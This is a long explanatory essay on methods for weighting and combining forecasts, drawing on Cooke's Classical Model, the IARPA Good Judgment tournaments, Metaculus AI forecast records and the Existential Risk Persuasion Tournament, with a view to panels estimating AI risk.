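Cooke and Goossens say that a problem suits this treatment only if related measurements exist, though the quantity itself may be impossible to measure in practice. For example, researchers can't deliberately poison people to measure how toxic a chemical is, but they have data on animals. Many AI risks meet this condition. A panel on AI-assisted fraud in 2031 could first estimate the losses that police will report for the current year, or the number of new cases that an incident database will add next quarter. A panel on cyberattacks could estimate the success rate in an evaluation that a company has run but not published, as long as nobody on the panel has seen the result.

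Cooke's method is much harder to apply to human extinction. Cooke and Goossens say that if no relevant calibration questions exist, the analyst should abandon this kind of consensus for another goal, such as surveying what experts think. The archive offers little support for arguing that questions about incidents and evaluations are relevant enough. The true answers to the client's questions became known in only two of the 45 early studies and none of the 33 later ones, so nearly all the evidence concerns whether performance on some calibration questions carries over to others in the same session. Hanea and Nane also mention two studies in which people who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities move together. The Great Lakes panel made forecasts for 2025 as well as 2006, so it may now be possible to check whether its weights still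 performed well two decades later.

Question format is another obstacle. Catastrophe questions are usually yes/no, and Hanea and Nane think calibration questions should have the same format as the questions the client wants answered. A version of the Classical Model for yes/no questions exists, but it needs many more questions, and the standard software doesn't include it. Ten questions about events with a 1% chance would all resolve no about 90% of the time, and with a 5% chance they would still do so about 60% of the time, so the results would do little to distinguish an expert who said 1% from one who said 5%. Asking for quantities, such as losses or numbers of incidents, avoids this problem for moderate harms.

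The calibration score also assumes that the questions are independent, which AI questions often aren't. If ten questions contain only as much evidence as five, R for expert B in the earlier table should be halved. This raises his calibration score from 0.002, which is low enough to dismiss him, to about 0.06, which is passable. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

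Even with good questions, performance weighting can reduce a panel to one person. In 15 of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, a single expert got all the weight. For fish stocks, this often makes little difference to the median. On AI catastrophe, where one panelist may say 0.1% and another 10%, the choice of expert could change the answer a hundredfold, based on ten questions about something else. An analyst using the method there should publish the equally weighted figure next to the weighted one, along with each expert's weight.

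## The IARPA geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Most of Cooke's panels answered about ten questions with known answers, which isn't many for measuring anyone's skill. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a much larger test from 2011 to 2015, a forecasting tournament on world events. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters, answered the same questions, and could combine their forecasters' answers however they liked. One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012.

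Each team had to submit a forecast every day for every open question (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*). Teams could not adjust a method after seeing how a question turned out, so the tournament was an out-of-sample test. Only the Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, remained after the second season. IARPA posed more than 500 questions, and *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) counts 482 that resolved, with 85, 114, 147 and 136 in the four seasons.

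Good Judgment began with 2,246 forecasters, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities and 653 traded in prediction markets (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

The tournament used an older form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every answer. It runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes/no question it is twice the score used so far, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. The project averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open, which rewarded people for being right early. If someone skipped a question, the project gave them the average score of the others in their experimental group, so skipping hard questions brought no advantage.

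Good Judgment produced the best forecasts in both of the seasons when it had rivals. This doesn't show which part of its approach was responsible, because besides aggregating forecasts it trained people, put them into teams and picked out the best. To separate these effects, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to different conditions. Both 45 minutes of training in probability and working in a team improved accuracy. For the second season, the project also formed teams from the top 2% of forecasters in the first, 60 people whom it called superforecasters. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week and 0.26 in the last, when they nearly matched the superforecasters' first-week accuracy.

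### The winning method, step by step

By the fourth season, the project's method for combining forecasts worked as follows.

1. Drop old forecasts. For ordinary teams, the method kept roughly the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question. For superforecasters, who updated their answers more diligently, it kept 73%.
2. Weight the people. Those with better past scores counted for more, and so did those who updated often, spent more time on the site, or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Past accuracy mattered most. The most accurate person in the ordinary teams had about 16 times the weight of the median person.
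3. Take the weighted mean.
4. Extremize it, by a factor of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. A weighted mean of 80% became 88.9% or 86.2%.

The project chose all these settings using only the first three seasons, then applied them to the 136 questions of the fourth. This table gives the results on the 0-to-2 scale, along with those of prediction markets that ran at the same time.

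| Crowd | Plain mean | Full method | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.215 |
| Superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.173 |

The full method improved on the plain mean by 11% for the ordinary crowd and 6% for the superforecasters. Choosing better forecasters helped more than any of the statistical techniques. A plain mean of 139 superforecasters easily beat the full method applied to 430 ordinary forecasters.

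Atanasov and colleagues report a single gain for the whole method, not the contribution of each step. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, ranked steps by how much they helped on data from the first season. Extremizing helped most, followed by discounting old forecasts and then weighting people by their test scores. However, they don't describe testing on held-out questions, and their ranking doesn't include weighting people by past accuracy.

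The superforecasters' market provides the clearest estimate of the effect of a single aggregation step. An extremizing factor of 1.32 had worked best on market prices in the third season. When Atanasov and colleagues applied it to the fourth, the score fell from 0.173 to 0.161, a 7% improvement from one parameter fitted on different questions and mostly different traders. The best factor in hindsight, 1.75, would have given a score of 0.158, so fitting the factor on the fourth season would have overstated its benefit by about a quarter.

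### Why extremizing worked

Baron and colleagues developed their two explanations for why extremizing helps, noise and missing information, after it unexpectedly improved the project's forecasts. They first attributed the improvement to noise, which pulls the mean toward 50%. Suppose the right answer is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and two forecasters miss those odds by a factor of seven in opposite directions. Their odds are 63 to 1 and 9 to 7, or probabilities of 98.4% and 56.3%, which average only 77.3%. Extremizing by about 1.8 restores the 90%. But noise of this kind shouldn't affect the median, and extremizing improved the median too.

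That left the caution of people who know they lack information. The median needs correcting only for caution, while the mean needs correcting for both caution and noise. Baron and colleagues could therefore distinguish the two effects by finding the best correction factor for the median and for the mean, using 80 yes/no questions from the first season. They did this separately for people who rated their own knowledge of a question as high and those who rated it as low.

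| Self-rated knowledge | Average used | Best factor | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

On this model, a factor of 1.78 for the median means that the better-informed people had shrunk their log-odds to 56% of what the pooled evidence supported. The less-informed people had shrunk theirs to 43%. This fits the theory well, since people who think they are missing more information should shrink their log-odds more.

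These improvements are in-sample, because the same questions were used to choose the factor and to measure its benefit. Baron and colleagues also left out a question they thought misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes forecasts on such questions worse. The factors are also less certain than they look. The paper gives an error of 0.05 for the factor of 2.43, but that is only how much the factor moved when one question was left out at a time. The usual formula for converting such movements into a standard error multiplies them by the square root of the number of questions, which gives roughly 0.45.

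Satopää and colleagues, whose data covered more than 1,300 forecasters, handle noise differently. Their logit model averages the log-odds and then multiplies the result by one factor. Averaging first should in theory remove most of the noise before any extremizing, and Baron and colleagues thought the model did slightly better in practice. By the fourth season the choice hardly mattered, with the project's tuned versions of the two methods scoring 0.156 and 0.157 on the superforecasters' answers.

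Extremizing fell substantially over the four years. Ungar and colleagues used factors between 3 and 4 in the first season, which would turn a mean of 80% into at least 98.5%. The project ended up using factors of 1.5 and 1.32. Part of the decline is probably because discarding old forecasts and giving better forecasters more weight had already made the average more extreme. Teams also share information, which leaves less for extremizing to correct.

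### When extremizing does harm

Shared evidence is the best-understood danger. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar build their model around how much forecasters' information overlaps. Ungar and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which everybody gives the same forecast and there may be no reason to extremize.

Some uncertainty can't be reduced by asking more people. Ungar and colleagues contrast currency rates, which experts predict no better than an average reader of the *Wall Street Journal*, with a rigged election in an obscure country, where somebody already knows the result. Extremizing makes sense for the election, because group members may each know only part of the answer, but much less sense for the currency. Questions about AI catastrophe later this century seem closer to the currency case because nobody knows the answer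 today, although panelists may well know different things about the technology.

A group can also share a starting point other than 50%, as in the earlier example of rain. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* describes how to estimate it. Each person forecasts the event and then guesses the average of the others' forecasts. The analyst uses these guesses to estimate the group's starting point, and extremizes away from it. This method improved calibration in experiments. It needs no past data, so an AI risk panel could try it by asking one extra question.

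For rare events, the harm can be large but hard to see in the Brier score. Suppose a group correctly assigns a 3% probability to each of many events. A factor of 1.5 turns that into 0.54%, and a factor of 3 turns it into 0.003%. The expected Brier score (on the 0-to-1 scale) rises from 0.0291 to 0.0297 and 0.0300, differences too small to notice in a few hundred questions. The expected log score rises from 0.135 to 0.162 and 0.313. Because the project tuned its method on Brier scores, the resulting factor could severely distort the low probabilities that matter most for catastrophe.

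Later tests on general questions from the forecasting site Metaculus give extremizing some support. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who favours averaging odds, tried two extremizing factors and found one that helped. He compared and scored them on the same questions, so the test wasn't strictly out-of-sample, but trying only two factors left little chance of picking one that did well by luck. A critic replied that the result was unsurprising because people already knew the Metaculus crowd was underconfident. Sevilla is also wary, pointing out in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* that the factor is one more thing an analyst is free to choose. Fixing it on theoretical grounds before any scoring would remove that freedom.

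### Weighting people by what they add

Good Judgment gave more weight to people with better scores. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) instead weighted people by how much worse the crowd would do without them. Suppose ten people give an average of 60% to an event that then happens, and one of them said 90%. Without her, the average would be 56.7% and the crowd's Brier score would be 0.188 instead of 0.160, so her contribution on that question is 0.028. Budescu and Chen average these contributions over all the questions a person answered, drop everyone whose average is negative, and weight the rest in proportion to their averages.

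They first tried this on a volunteer website called Forecasting ACE, using 104 events and the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. They left out one event at a time and computed the weights from the rest. The scores below are converted to the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Positive contributors, equally weighted | 0.135 |
| Plain mean of the 420 | 0.163 |
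| Best scorers only, weighted by past score | 0.199 |
| All 420, weighted by past score | 0.227 |

Contribution weights beat the plain mean by 28%, and well over half of that gain came from choosing whom to include. Weights based on past scores did much worse than no weights. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to be right and wrong together, so a good score often means only that the questions were easy. People on this site also chose their own questions, which makes the problem worse. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by comparing people's scores within each question before setting weights.

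Leaving out one event at a time still allows later events to influence the weights for earlier ones. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a stricter test on 90 new events in early 2012, updating the weights as events resolved. The contribution weights did better than the plain mean on 71 of the 90. The paper reports a 39% improvement, but the average score went from 0.164 to 0.121, which is 26% by the formula used for the first set and still a large gain. The improvement was smaller under a log score, at 7% on the original events. On the 16 new events that concerned the economy, the weights made the forecasts about a third worse.

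Their other test used professional economists, whom the European Central Bank surveys every quarter about inflation and growth. The economists spread their probability over ranges of possible values, and each year's weights were based only on earlier years. On a scale where 100 is perfect and an equal spread over seven ranges gets 57.15, the weighted forecast of inflation scored 60.97, compared with 57.86 for the plain mean. Weighting can't do much if a group knows nothing useful. For GDP growth, it raised the score only slightly, from 53.39 to 54.48, and both scores were worse than that of an equal spread.

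The survey also gives some evidence on whether forecasting skill transfers, because the same economists forecast both inflation and growth. Of these economists, 27% improved the crowd's forecasts of both, 32% made both worse, and 41% improved one and worsened the other. So 59% had the same effect on both forecasts, compared with the roughly half expected by chance if the two skills were unrelated. Inflation and growth are closely related figures for the same economy. Skill at forecasting benchmark scores would have to transfer much further to help with forecasting AI disasters.

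### Small crowds of good forecasters

A simpler use of track records is to pick a few good judges and average their answers equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recommended groups of three to six experts. The version published in 2014 used simulations and 90 archival data sets, and found that averages of five well-chosen judges were accurate in a wide range of settings. They rank judges by past errors and use the best ones on other questions, so the approach is out-of-sample by design. It also avoids giving one lucky person most of the weight, which Cooke's method sometimes does.

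Budescu and Chen found something similar in the inflation forecasts. The equally weighted average of the six best contributors scored 62.57, better than the weighted average of all positive contributors, which scored 60.97. Averages of fewer than three people scored worse than the average of the whole crowd. They found the peak at six by trying every size on the test data, so the exact number isn't reliable.

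For probabilities, the evidence comes from the superforecasters. Atanasov and colleagues repeatedly drew two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, and took the plain mean of their forecasts. This mean scored 0.176 on average, only slightly worse than the 0.166 for all ten teams, and every pair they drew beat the full method applied to the ordinary crowd. But superforecasters worked in teams with each other, so some of their advantage may come from that collaboration rather than from selection.

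Selecting skilled forecasters works only if their skill lasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers the first two seasons, followed 743 people who made over 150,000 forecasts and found their skill surprisingly consistent over time. Among ordinary forecasters who stated probabilities, Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between people's rank in one season and their rank in the next. At that correlation, a forecaster who finished at the 90th percentile would on average be at about the 65th the following year. That is enough consistency to be useful in a crowd of hundreds, but it is a weak basis for trusting one person. On a panel of 15, someone with 16 times the weight of each colleague would supply more than half of the answer.

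### Markets and polls

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the combined forecast. People who are confident or have done well can bet more, which in effect gives their views more weight. An alternative, which researchers call a prediction poll, is to ask people for probabilities and combine them with a formula.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 study by Atanasov and colleagues, compared prediction markets with prediction polls on 261 questions from the tournament, with more than 2,400 people assigned at random. The market beat the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the polls beat the market when people worked in teams and the project applied its weights, discounted old forecasts and extremized the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for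 a long time. The project set its parameters at the start of each season from earlier data, so this too was a test on new questions. The study left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

The market in that study was a continuous double auction, where each trade needs another trader willing to take the other side. In the third season, the project also ran markets in which a computer always quoted a price and moved it after each trade. In a new market priced at $50, buying 100 shares raised the price to $59.87. On 147 questions, with traders assigned at random, the computer-run market scored 0.211 and the auction scored 0.245. Most of the difference came from questions with few traders.

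The fourth season compared polls with the better kind of market. The polls did slightly better for both crowds (0.203 to 0.215, and 0.156 to 0.173 for the superforecasters), but the differences could have been due to chance. Part of the polls' lead also came from extremizing, which the project applied to the polls but not to the market prices. With extremizing, the superforecasters' market scored 0.161, close to the 0.156 for their polls.

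Forecasting projects may not need to choose between markets and polls. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with traders' stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so traders must have known things that their trades did not fully reveal. Polls also have an advantage for building track records, because rankings in the polls were about twice as stable from season to season as rankings by market earnings, which can depend heavily on one large bet. Even so, people who reached the top 2% through markets did just as well as other new superforecasters when they later joined the polls.

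### Why weights lose in economics

In economics, fitted weights are often less accurate than a plain average, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. This finding and the tournament results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The main reason is estimation error, since analysts have to set the weights from past scores, which contain a lot of luck.

As a rough calculation, suppose one forecaster is truly better than another by 0.02 on the Brier score, and the gap between them on a single question varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 25 independent questions, the better forecaster will still have the worse record 31% of the time. That falls to 16% after 100 questions and about 2% after 400. When many forecasters are compared, the top-ranked one is even more likely to owe the position partly to luck.

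The tournament was about as favourable to weighting as a real forecasting exercise can be. It had hundreds of volunteers of very different ability, and more than a hundred questions resolved in most seasons. Its fitting method also penalised large parameters, which limits how closely it can fit noise. Professional economists are fewer and read much the same data, so the true differences in their skill are smaller and harder to measure. A survey that asks about inflation once a quarter needs 25 years to produce a hundred answers, and by then the economy and the forecasters have changed. These problems probably help explain why Budescu and Chen's weights failed on economic questions, although 16 questions are too few to settle that.

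*Getting more wisdom from the crowd* gives a statistical test of whether an analyst has seen enough judgments to trust a weighted average over a plain one. In the paper's simulations, the test was a better guide to that decision than cross-validation. The test starts by assuming equal weights and rejects them only when the data are strong enough. That assumption seems right for AI risk panels, which are small and usually have no scored history.

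IARPA later ran a successor, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups combined human judgment with machine models. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the competition randomly assigned forecasters to the groups at the start of each season, which prevented a group from winning just by recruiting better people. This also left each group only six to eight months to identify its good forecasters, whereas Good Judgment had made its largest gains by carrying its best forecasters over from one year to the next. The new groups had to weight forecasters using whatever evidence they had so far, much as an AI forecasting project would in its first year.

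## AI questions on Metaculus

IARPA's questions were mostly about geopolitics. Metaculus, a website where thousands of volunteers forecast anything from elections to benchmark scores, has a public record of resolved AI questions. Between 2021 and 2023, several people used this record to judge how good forecasts about AI were, and their verdicts ranged from close to random to clearly better than simple baselines. They disagreed mostly because they counted different questions, scored them at different times and used different aggregates.

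### Two aggregates from the same forecasts

The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, a forecast loses weight as newer ones arrive, regardless of how much time has passed. Forecasters' track records don't affect the weighting. Metaculus hides this median when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones. By default, the median excludes forecasts from bots, which have their own tournaments.

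The Metaculus Prediction started from the same forecasts, weighted forecasters by their track records and then extremized the result. Everyone began with a reputation of −0.5. When a question resolved, the system compared each forecaster's points with the other forecasters' points on that question, and a person's reputation was an average of these comparisons. Late forecasts usually earned fewer points, so someone could lose reputation for a good forecast made late. Metaculus introduced the algorithm in June 2017, kept refining it and never fully published it.

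Metaculus published both live predictions and "postdictions", which are what its current algorithm would have predicted for old questions. Only the live predictions were out-of-sample, because each postdiction was calibrated on all the other questions, including ones that resolved later. A widely shared claim that the weighted aggregate beat the community median by 24% on yes/no questions from 2015 to 2021 rested on postdictions. In the live record from July 2018 onward, the weighted aggregate did slightly worse than the community, with Brier scores of 0.108 versus 0.107 at resolution, and 0.156 versus 0.147 over the whole time the questions were open.

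Other parts of the live record favour the weighted aggregate by small margins. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports 0.107 for the weighted aggregate against 0.108. The employee analysed up to 1,033 yes/no questions on all topics and found the weighted aggregate ahead in most comparisons. The employee also tested keeping only the best forecasters, ranked by reputation before each question opened. The median of the top five always did worse than the median of everyone else, and even the top 30 never clearly beat the full community. The Good Judgment Project, in contrast, had success with small crowds. Two likely reasons for the difference are that reputation partly measures participation, and that a few forecasts become outdated over a long question while a large crowd keeps supplying new ones.

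Metaculus retired the weighted aggregate in November 2024, though visitors can still look up its record. Simpler rules may be able to replace it. At a Metaculus hackathon, Peter Wildeford entered a rule that averages log-odds and extremizes only some of the results. Metaculus' *The Million Prediction Hackathon Winners* reports that this rule outperformed the Metaculus Prediction, but like any tuned rule, it would need an out-of-sample test.

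### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023 an analyst filtered Metaculus's track record page by the category "Artificial intelligence" and got a Brier score of 0.237 for the community. He described the forecasts as close to random because this score was so near the 0.25 baseline. Metaculus (2023) replied in May with its own analysis, which included every question in any of four AI categories. This gave 64 yes/no questions, on which the community scored 0.207.

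Both figures came from the same site and differed mainly in the category chosen. The track record page showed these scores in April 2023, and they average each question over the whole time it was open.

| Questions counted | Number | Community | Weighted aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" category | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
| "AI and Machine Learning" category | 45 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
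| "AI ambiguity" series | 7 | 0.203 | 0.051 |
| "AI Milestones" series | 7 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| Any AI category | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All topics | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

Many questions belong to more than one category. The totals imply that the 18 AI questions outside the "Artificial intelligence" category averaged about 0.15, close to the score for all topics. When Metaculus added them, the community's lead over a 50% answer more than doubled, although nothing about AI forecasting had changed. Scores also depend on when they are calculated. At resolution, when much of the uncertainty has gone, the community scored 0.198 on the narrow category.

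The weighted aggregate's lead is even more sensitive to which questions are included. It totals 3.2 Brier points over all 64 questions, and about a third of that comes from the seven questions in the "AI ambiguity" series. The aggregate's score is also somewhat uncertain. Metaculus reported 0.182 in May, but in the April figures the score is 0.160 over the questions' whole lifetimes and 0.182 only when measured a tenth of the way through them.

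Another possible baseline is the historical frequency among related questions that had already resolved, which would have scored 0.248 on 56 of the AI questions. The community's score of 0.207 was better, but with 64 questions the margin is uncertain. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a standard error of 0.025, so 0.207 is less than two standard errors below 0.25. The uncertainty would be larger if the 64 questions were related to one another.

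Metaculus defended the score with a simulation. It assumed that the community's average probability for each of the 64 questions was exactly right and drew random outcomes many times. The community scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. The forecasts may therefore have been well calibrated, and the score was mediocre partly because so many forecasts were near 50%. But they gave little help to anyone who wanted to know which AI events would happen.

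Forecasts were better on the 88 numeric questions. On the CRPS, the community scored 0.096 and the weighted aggregate 0.103, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range. That is a weak baseline, and a no-change or trend forecast would have been a harder test.

The weighted aggregate won on yes/no questions and lost on numeric ones, probably because of extremizing, which makes forecasts more confident. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the community was already overconfident on the worst numeric AI questions, and extremizing made this worse. The community wasn't overconfident on yes/no questions, so extremizing did less harm there. An extremizing factor fitted on one question format may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same forecasters and subject.

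### How far ahead the forecasts were made

The most striking comparison from 2023 takes the "Artificial intelligence" category and scores both aggregates at fixed times before resolution.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Weighted aggregate | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.128 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.142 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.119 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.107 | 0.254 |
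| 3 years | 1 | 0.007 | 0.292 |

On forecasts made a year ahead, the community did no better than a coin flip, while the weighted aggregate seems to have been excellent. A few questions could account for this difference, which would otherwise be the best evidence in the Metaculus record for weighting AI forecasters by past performance. The gap of 0.147 over 13 questions totals only 1.9 Brier points. If the community gave 70% and the weighted aggregate gave 10% on four questions that resolved no, those four would produce the whole gap, even if the two aggregates agreed on the other nine. If the four concerned the same model or benchmark, there would be even fewer independent tests.

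The rows also cover different questions, since only long-lived ones can have a score a year ahead. This probably explains why the weighted aggregate seems to improve as the outcome gets further away. Across the whole site, longer-lived questions resolved yes less often, which makes a good score easier to get. Across all topics, 334 questions had a forecast a year ahead, and the gap among them was much smaller, 0.111 against 0.145.

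### Too fast or too slow

An analysis from July 2021 examined whether the Metaculus community expected too much progress or too little, which a Brier score doesn't show. It used the community's forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life. The 41 relevant yes/no questions all ran for less than a year, and most asked whether some development would occur by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the probability of a count that low would have been about 2.5%.

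Forecasters at the time erred towards expecting faster AI progress than occurred, but the evidence for this was weak, because AI questions tend to resolve together and using the lower quartile of forecasts instead of the median raises the probability from 2.5% to 25%. Of the 16 numeric questions, eight pointed to faster progress than expected and eight to slower. Fourteen of the 16 answers fell outside the middle half of the forecast distribution, when about eight should have, so overconfidence was a clearer problem than a bias towards faster or slower progress. Seven questions about when something would happen had resolved, six of them earlier than expected. That is nearly inevitable, because long-range questions whose events come late are still open.

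The Brier score alone would not have revealed the possible bias. It was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if the same probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

### The AI Progress tournament

A larger set of numeric questions came from a prize tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the weighted aggregate as it stood when each question closed. It used a log score, on which higher is better and a forecast spread evenly over the permitted range gets zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions closed a year or more before the answer was known, which is unusual for Metaculus.

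A few questions had a large effect on the average. Two were about how much performance a dollar would buy in graphics chips. Forecasters expected the usual improvement, but prices rose sharply after the pandemic, and by January 2022 the true figure was 23, against a median forecast of 69. The average would have been 0.93 without those two questions. Two others were about the best score on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the answer happened to be at the lower edge of the permitted range, where the forecast had a lot of probability. Without those two, the average would have been 0.54.

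Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters erred in opposite directions on different topics. They underestimated benchmark scores. Of 32 benchmark answers, 15 fell in the quarter of the forecast distribution representing the fastest progress, compared with the eight expected by chance. In object detection, for example, the median forecast for January 2022 was 58.9 points, but the best system reached 63.3. Forecasters overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and 15 of 17 paper counts were below the median forecast. Their forecasts for economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

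These errors are consistent with AI's test performance improving faster than its wider effects grew, but Prieto is cautious about that interpretation. The supercomputers in the computing questions mostly ran scientific simulations, and paper counts over a few months depend on conference deadlines. The questions also overlap a lot. Several cover the same benchmark or the same kind of paper on three different dates, so misjudging one trend can count as three errors.

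Accuracy didn't change detectably with the time between a question's close and its resolution, which ranged from about four months to two years. But the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a change of roughly 0.7 per year in either direction, which is as large as the average score. The number of forecasters, between 25 and 100 per question, made no difference either, and Prieto suspects that adding people to crowds of that size no longer helps.

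Hobbhahn (2022) was more favourable in an earlier analysis, *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, which examined 22 resolved forecasts on the same four topics and judged their accuracy and calibration to be generally decent. A smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 drew on top forecasters and AI safety experts. Its 11 numeric questions had an average score of 1.77, again with no sign of bias. Its 23 yes/no questions weakly suggested that forecasts had been underconfident, another sign that yes/no and numeric forecasts may need different corrections.

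### Questions that never enter the score

All of these tallies leave out questions without a recorded outcome. Metaculus marks a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because a data source has disappeared, and since April 2023 it has annulled questions whose terms proved unworkable. It scores neither kind, which can bias a track record because some badly written questions can resolve yes or be annulled but have no realistic way to resolve no.

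Questions also drop out of the record when nobody gets around to resolving them. While the 2021 analysis was in circulation, the person who had written many of the site's AI questions said he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't done so. The analysis used 64 resolved questions, so the missing ones could have changed its conclusion about the direction of error.

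Later studies also select their questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) kept 568 yes/no questions resolved from 2019 to 2025, each with an unambiguous outcome and at least 20 forecasters, although Metaculus had resolved more than 1,700 yes/no questions by April 2023. Such a filter favours popular, well-written questions, which may also be easier to forecast.

More recent evidence on the community's accuracy is favorable but mostly concerns subjects other than AI. In a yearly forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the community placed in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. On AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a contest by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. Neither result updates the 2023 scores, and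 most of the questions behind the tournament's figures came due before ChatGPT appeared or very soon after. To set weights for AI forecasters today, an analyst would first have to score the newer questions, choosing the categories, the time of scoring and the treatment of annulled questions before looking at the results.

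## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Metaculus record shows how well a crowd forecasts AI benchmarks and milestones, but not whether people who forecast these well also judge the risk of catastrophe better. Studying that requires both kinds of forecast from the same people, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected from 169 participants between June and October 2022. The participants forecast near-term developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and estimated the chance that AI and other threats would kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it, by dates up to 2100.

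The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. Its researchers include Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the Good Judgment Project. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the proposal behind the tournament, called for holding forecasters strictly accountable on short-term questions while trying new methods on long-term ones. Debates about long-term questions tend to stall because nobody can reliably weigh the competing claims.

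### Participants, stages and rewards

In a post written with the institute, Williams counts 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 80 experts. Some summaries swap these numbers, but the experts listed by field in the institute's full report add up to 80: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally.

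Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample of their group. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part and that three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting.

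The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

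For short-run questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. It also paid people whose explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so for the long-run questions participants stated their own beliefs without a reward for accuracy. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and could earn money for accurate predictions.

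About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how much participants changed their minds, but a less serious one for the overall estimates.

### The catastrophe forecasts

The table shows each group's median forecast for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. For each specific cause, the experts' forecasts come from specialists in that field.

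| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed on the last row, where both could base their answers on a long record of asteroid impacts and similar events. So the experts don't exaggerate every small probability.

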